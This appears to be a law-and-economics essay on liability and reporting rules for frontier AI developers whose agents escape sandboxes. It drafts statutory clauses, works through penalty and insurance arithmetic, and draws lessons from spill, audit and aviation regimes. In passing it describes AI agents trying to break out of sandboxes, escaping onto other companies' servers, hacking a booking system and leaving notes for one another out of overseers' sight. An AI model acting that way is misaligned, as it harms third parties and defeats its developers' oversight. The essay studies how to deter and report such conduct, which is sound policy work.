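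The FRONTIER Act has also changed since July. The original would have prevented states from imposing their own rules on reporting, transparency and audits for catastrophic AI risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this restriction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that a revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It describes the FRONTIER Act as one of three serious frontier AI bills, along with a draft SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

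### Three illustrative clauses

The following clauses are simplified, and a real statute would need many more definitions. The first is an abstract endangerment offence:

> A developer commits an offence if it tests the hacking ability of a frontier model, with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off, in a sandbox that does not meet the published containment standard.

A duty to meet a sandbox standard gives clear warning, because a developer can compare its sandbox with the standard before starting. Its value depends on how good the standard is. Sachoulidou notes a concern that companies that help write AI standards may put cutting their own costs ahead of reducing the danger. If the standard were poor, a developer that met it would be safe from prosecution even if it knew of a hole in its sandbox that the standard didn't cover.

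The second clause imposes liability for an escape without fault:

> If an AI agent that a developer is running enters a computer system without permission from whoever controls that system, the developer must stop the agent, report the entry within 72 hours of discovering it, pay the reasonable costs of anyone who has to respond, and pay a fixed civil penalty. It is no defence that the developer took care.

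This is the easiest clause to prove and the harshest on careful companies, which is why its penalty is civil. It is also very broad. Developers run agents for millions of customers, and the clause would cover incidents as small as an agent allegedly hacking a booking system to get its user into a fitness class. A regulator would need the power to waive the penalty in trivial cases. The AI Kill Switch Act has a comparable exception for minor breaches that a company corrects within 30 days.

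The third clause adapts Slabe's offence by replacing harm with loss of control:

> (1) Before running an AI agent, a developer must record which computer systems the agent may use. The developer may not list another person's system without that person's permission.
>
> (2) The developer commits an offence if the agent operates outside the listed systems and the developer cannot stop it or does not know what it is doing.
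>
> (3) If the agent operates outside the listed systems and the developer knows what the agent is doing and can stop it, the developer must stop it at once, and commits an offence by failing to do so.
>
> (4) A developer charged under (2) is not guilty if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions to prevent the event.

Subsection (1) prevents a developer from avoiding the offence by setting no limits. It would also treat visitors to an ordinary public website as having permission. Subsection (3) covers situations like the June episode, in which staff may have had control and not used it. Unlike the second clause, this clause would also cover an agent that left its sandbox but stayed inside the developer's own network.

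### Four test cases

If an agent spends a night trying to break out of its sandbox and fails, the second and third clauses don't apply, because it never got out. The first applies only if the sandbox was below standard. The developer is then guilty even though the containment worked, just as a driver over the alcohol limit is guilty even after getting home safely. A legislature might still want to know about serious attempts, and it could require developers to report them without making the attempt an offence.

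In the second case, the agent escapes through a flaw nobody knew about, enters a hospital's network and leaves an hour later without changing anything. Under the first clause, the developer has committed no offence if its sandbox met the standard. Under the second, it must report the entry and pay the penalty. Under the third, it is guilty unless it can prove that it took precautions. Slabe's offence wouldn't apply unless the harm exceeded the threshold. The hospital may still suffer a loss, though, because it will probably pay somebody to check its systems once it learns about the entry.

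Suppose the agent enters a small company's servers and copies its passwords, and the company spends $200,000 on rebuilding. Under the second clause, the developer pays the $200,000 as well as the penalty. Under the third, the cost could increase the fine, but if the developer proves that it took all reasonable precautions, it avoids conviction and the company recovers nothing, even if the company was just as careful. A legislature could avoid this by combining the second clause's payment rule with the third clause's offence.

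| Case | Unsafe test (abstract endangerment) | Escape without fault | Failure to prevent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt blocked inside the sandbox | Offence only if the sandbox was below standard | Nothing | Nothing |
| Escape with no damage | Offence only if the sandbox was below standard | Stop, report and pay the penalty | Offence unless the developer proves its precautions |
| Escape that costs a third party $200,000 | Offence only if the sandbox was below standard | Stop, report, and pay the costs and the penalty | Offence unless the developer proves its precautions; no automatic compensation |
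| Deliberate publication of weights | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

None of the clauses covers a developer that publishes a model's weights, because publication isn't a test and the developer isn't running the copies other people download. Slabe's definition of deployment includes public release, so his offence could apply, but only after a copy had caused enough harm.

A drafter could extend the third clause to treat the developer as running every copy. Since the developer can't stop the copies or know what they are doing, it would risk conviction whenever one went wrong, and its only defence would be that publishing the model was reasonable. That would come close to banning the publication of capable models, and a legislature that wants such a ban should say so.

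It makes more sense to regulate publication when the developer is deciding whether to publish and still has the only copy. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the release of weights as an example of a change that would require a new assessment of catastrophic risk and a public report. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would go further and require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.

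## Would such liability make developers more careful or less open?

Making developers liable for escapes would probably make them more careful, but it would also give them an incentive to hide any escape that nobody else has noticed. A legislature can reduce that incentive by setting a much lower penalty for escapes that developers report than for those they conceal. The theory is well developed, but the evidence comes from chemical spills, factory pollution and aviation, and only part of it applies to a handful of very large AI companies.

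### Care and the amount of activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how the two rules encourage people to reduce accidents. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has good reason to take the care that a court will check but no reason to do less of the activity. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident, so it may also do less of the activity.

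Suppose each test of an AI agent causes outsiders an average of $200 in harm even when the developer takes all reasonable care, and an extra test is worth $50 to the developer. Under negligence, the developer runs the test. Under strict liability, it would lose $150 on the test, so it doesn't run it. Over 20,000 such tests, the negligence rule would leave society $3 million worse off than strict liability would.

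This difference matters only if courts ignore the decision to carry on the activity at all. Weil thinks they largely do, and that negligence law therefore can't hold a developer liable if it took every known precaution before an unpredictable failure. Ramakrishnan replies that developing or releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. He cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which Lord Reid said that nobody should play cricket on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk to others. That is a good answer for the release of a model, a single decision that lawyers can examine, but a court is much less likely to ask whether a developer needed the last 5,000 of its 20,000 tests.

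### Harm too large to pay for

Neither rule works properly if the company can't pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it would cost $30,000.

Suppose an AI developer worth $200 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is 0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million a year. A better sandbox that halved the risk for $300 million a year would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $100 million in expected liability, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

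Negligence can lead to more care than strict liability here. Suppose a cheaper safeguard also halves the risk, costs $150 million a year, and is what a court would call reasonable care. Under strict liability, it saves the developer $100 million, which is less than it costs. Under negligence, installing it removes all liability and saves $200 million, so the developer installs it. Even under negligence, though, the developer would not spend $300 million.

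By contrast, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care when precautions cost money rather than effort. A likely reason is that the owners would lose that money anyway if the company went bankrupt, so safety costs them slightly less. With a 0.1% chance of bankruptcy, this reduces the effective cost of a $150 million safeguard by at most $150,000.

A developer that has already caused ruinous harm has even less to lose. Ramakrishnan warns that it might take larger risks while the lawsuit is pending, hoping to earn enough to survive. A manager can serve a prison sentence however little money the company has left to pay a fine, which is one reason to keep criminal offences for the worst conduct.

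### A price for each escape

A legislature could fill the gap by imposing liability for events that are more common than disasters. Weil's near-miss damages would do this only after someone had suffered a loss, but a penalty for escapes could apply without any loss.

If the developer in the example expects four escapes a year, a penalty of $200 million for each would add $800 million to its expected liability, bringing the total to $1 billion, which equals the expected harm. If the $300 million sandbox halved both the number of escapes and the chance of disaster, it would save the developer $400 million in penalties and $100 million in other liability, so the developer would buy it.

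That calculation assumes that the government hears about every escape. If it learns of only one in four, the penalty for each known escape has to rise to $800 million to have the same effect. But a developer that discovers an escape then faces a certain $800 million penalty if it reports and a one-in-four chance of that penalty if it keeps quiet. Keeping quiet costs $200 million on average, which is $600 million less than reporting. A lower detection rate therefore requires a larger penalty, which gives developers more reason to hide escapes.

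Some escapes are much easier to hide than others. Hugging Face found the intruders on its servers in July before it knew whose they were, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping that escape secret. But nobody outside OpenAI could have seen the notes that its agents left for one another in May.

### Why a developer might stop looking

Ramakrishnan thinks liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, even though he defends negligence law as the best of the available liability rules. A developer that tests for a danger and records the results may later have to give them to a claimant, who could use them to help prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk. Proof that the company knew can lead to punitive damages. Makers of chemicals and cars have the same incentive to avoid testing and disclosure, but regulators can require them to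 test their products and report defects. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable American regime for AI.

Strict liability removes only part of this problem, because the claimant must still prove that the model caused the harm. Suppose a developer can either publish a model's weights or offer the model as a service that keeps logs. If a criminal uses the service to attack somebody, the logs may identify the model, whereas a downloaded copy may leave no such record. The developer is then less likely to be held liable if it publishes the weights, even if publishing them is more dangerous. Under negligence, a court might find the decision to publish careless, which gives the developer a reason not to do it. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability provides no such incentive.

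In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz quotes a similar warning from Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's business school. He says the worst result would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities for fear that a report would automatically bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, and may have given other developers that fear. Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed incidents before the state sued, so their behaviour since then will be a better test of whether the lawsuit discourages disclosure.

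Lawsuits can also reveal information. A claimant in a negligence case has to find out what the company knew and what precautions it took. Ramakrishnan gives the example of the lawsuit brought by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. He also cites evidence that injured people's lawyers have helped start car recalls.

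*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. It cites research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said the same about nuclear companies. This is plausible where care is a defence, but where it isn't, the same records can be used to prove the escape and can't excuse it.

### What happened with toxic spills

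The economists Anna Alberini and David Austin tested strict liability by comparing American states. The federal Superfund law applies everywhere, but most states also have their own laws for polluted sites that the federal programme doesn't cover. Under these laws, 27 states imposed strict liability in 1987, and 40 did by 1995. The others relied on negligence.

*Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) analysed spills reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1995. After allowing for the amount of industry, it found that states with strict liability generally had 30% to 70% more spills than other states. People in those states may report more of their spills, and the results for acids and chlorine gave this explanation some support. Small plants also seemed to cause a disproportionate share of the spills under strict liability.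 Separate analyses of the two groups of states predicted 9.5 acid spills a year for an average state under strict liability and 10.9 under negligence, figures too close to tell apart.

States with bad spills may also be the most likely to adopt strict liability. When Alberini and Austin (1999) tried to allow for this in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, their estimate of strict liability's effect on the number of people injured in spills changed direction.

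| Method | Estimated injuries under strict liability, compared with negligence |
|---|---|
| Compare states, allowing for their industry and other features | More than twice as many |
| Also allow for each state's lasting peculiarities | About 40% more |
| Also model why states adopt strict liability | About half as many |

The favourable estimate in the last row is fragile. Alberini and Austin relied partly on states' past spills to predict which would adopt strict liability, but past spills may also predict future ones. They could not calculate margins of error that fully accounted for the uncertainty in predicting adoption, and changes over the years offset part of the apparent benefit. A separate calculation for the strict liability states alone suggested a slower improvement, with injuries falling by about 10% in five years. In a later version of the paper, Austin and Alberini (2001)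 again concluded that strict liability reduces spills when the analysis accounts for why states adopted it.

Small companies may respond differently to liability because they have few assets to lose. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and the plant discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. By the time the EPA fined the company $3.8 million, it was worth $32.

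The same thing could happen with AI. Few small companies could afford to train a frontier model, but a developer could easily pay a small company to run its most dangerous tests. A law that made the developer liable for any escape during a contractor's tests would remove the advantage of outsourcing them.

The spill studies are a poor guide to AI in other ways. They cover thousands of factories with familiar hazards, and they measure what state laws about clean-up costs added to an existing federal law. There are perhaps five or six frontier AI developers, so a change of management at one could alter the accident figures more than any change in the law. The studies are still useful as a warning about those figures, because a rise in reported escapes after a new law might be due to better reporting, more testing or worse containment.

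### Pollution audits

In 1995 the EPA adopted a policy to encourage companies to report their own violations. According to Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the policy cancels or reduces civil penalties if a company finds a violation through a documented audit, discloses it and corrects it within 60 days. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rules.

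Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied how factories under the Clean Air Act behaved after joining this scheme. On average, the factories had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less often. The improvement appeared among factories with clean records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of it among those with a history of violations. In a later version (2011), they concluded that the companies that came forward had generally earned the lighter treatment.

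The threat of enforcement still seems to matter. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that companies were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken action against them, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Some other researchers found no link between inspections and use of the policy. Another weakness is that companies mostly reported minor violations, as the law professor Chris Sanchirico and the economist Alexander Pfaff found.

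An AI regulator could expect the same problem. A developer might report a hundred agents that opened the wrong file and say nothing about one that reached a hospital's systems. The EPA can also send inspectors to a factory and compare its emissions with a permit, but an AI regulator would have no long compliance record to consult. However, there are so few frontier developers that the regulator could inspect them all.

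### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain. Their airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over their licences, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares its findings. A pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

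Denmark is a clearer test because it changed its law. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year. Parliament then promised them confidentiality and immunity if they reported promptly, and made it an offence not to report. They filed more than 900 in the first year. The increase is strong evidence that fear had kept controllers quiet, but it doesn't show how many accidents the new law prevented.

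Individual pilots and controllers can report anonymously because there are so many of them. A report that thousands of agents had escaped from a company's largest computing cluster would identify the company even without naming it. Aviation's approach would therefore suit AI engineers better than AI companies. An engineer who had left a sandbox connected to the internet could report the mistake without fearing prosecution, while the company remained liable for the escape.

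### Making reports cheaper than silence

A legislature can set a lower penalty for an escape that the developer reports than for one it hides. In the earlier example, the government discovered one in four hidden escapes, so an $800 million penalty for concealment cost the developer $200 million on average. If the penalty for a reported escape were slightly less than $200 million, the developer would be better off reporting and would have almost as much reason to prevent escapes as before.

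This still gives the developer little reason to look for escapes. A developer that looks and reports pays just under $200 million per escape, while one that doesn't look pays $200 million on average. If the penalty for a reported escape fell to $150 million, finding and reporting all four would save $200 million a year, which could pay for a good monitoring system. But expected penalties would fall from $800 million to $600 million, so the developer would have less reason to prevent escapes. A direct legal duty to monitor agents would avoid some of that trade-off.

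Ramakrishnan suggests heavier damages for a developer that injures someone and either failed to disclose the incident or made no reasonable effort to discover it. He would also consider heavier damages for developers that don't hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for not hiring them. These measures would apply only after a successful lawsuit, so they would not penalise a developer that hid a harmless escape. He doubts any change to liability would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks under independent supervision.

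Another option is to separate the people who collect reports from those who punish. When an American aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the cause, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Claimants can still prove their case with other evidence. An AI law could similarly keep the report out of evidence but allow the underlying logs. If the logs were protected too, a developer could put the worst facts in a report and leave victims with nothing to use in court.

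Reduced penalties for prompt reporting also need limits. If a developer could avoid every penalty by reporting escapes, it might treat them as routine. The Danish and American aviation schemes avoid this by excluding accidents, and an AI scheme could exclude escapes that injured people or that managers had knowingly allowed.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could increase the money available to pay for harm. If the developer worth $200 billion had to insure against the full $1 trillion, the fair premium would be $1 billion a year, equal to the expected harm. The developer would not buy that much cover voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses it could never have paid itself.

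In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) concluded that compulsory cover improves safety when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but can weaken it when they can't. An insurer that could verify that the $300 million sandbox halved the risk would cut the premium by $500 million, and the developer would buy the sandbox. An insurer that couldn't verify this would charge the same either way, and the developer would have less reason to be careful than without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the disaster.

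Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, thinks insurers would inspect frontier developers closely, as they do nuclear plants. Trout proposes strict but capped liability, with compulsory insurance, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. That wording would include some escapes that hurt nobody, though the liability would still be for harm. Competing insurers have little reason to pay for safety research that would also help their rivals, but Trout expects them to pool their resources to offer such large cover, which would remove that obstacle. Insurers would also have to model the risks and monitor developers, because there have been too few disasters to calculate premiums from. When a power company ignored warnings from the American nuclear industry's own safety body, that body took them to the company's board and the regulator, and two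 top executives lost their jobs.

Trout would cap liability because unlimited insurance would be too expensive, and thinks a cap far above $200 billion would reduce the amount of AI development without making it more careful. That is true only if a $200 billion cap would already lead developers to buy every worthwhile precaution, and the $300 million sandbox shows how it might not. The supply of insurance is a more serious limit. The American nuclear scheme can provide about $16 billion for one accident, less than 2% of the trillion dollars in the example, and it draws on more than 90 reactors. A few AI developers could not spread the risk nearly as widely.

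Compulsory insurance would at least give an outside insurer a financial interest in finding out about escapes. The insurer could make prompt reporting a condition of cover and send its own engineers to check the logs. It would have little reason to publish their findings, so the law would still need to require a report to the government.
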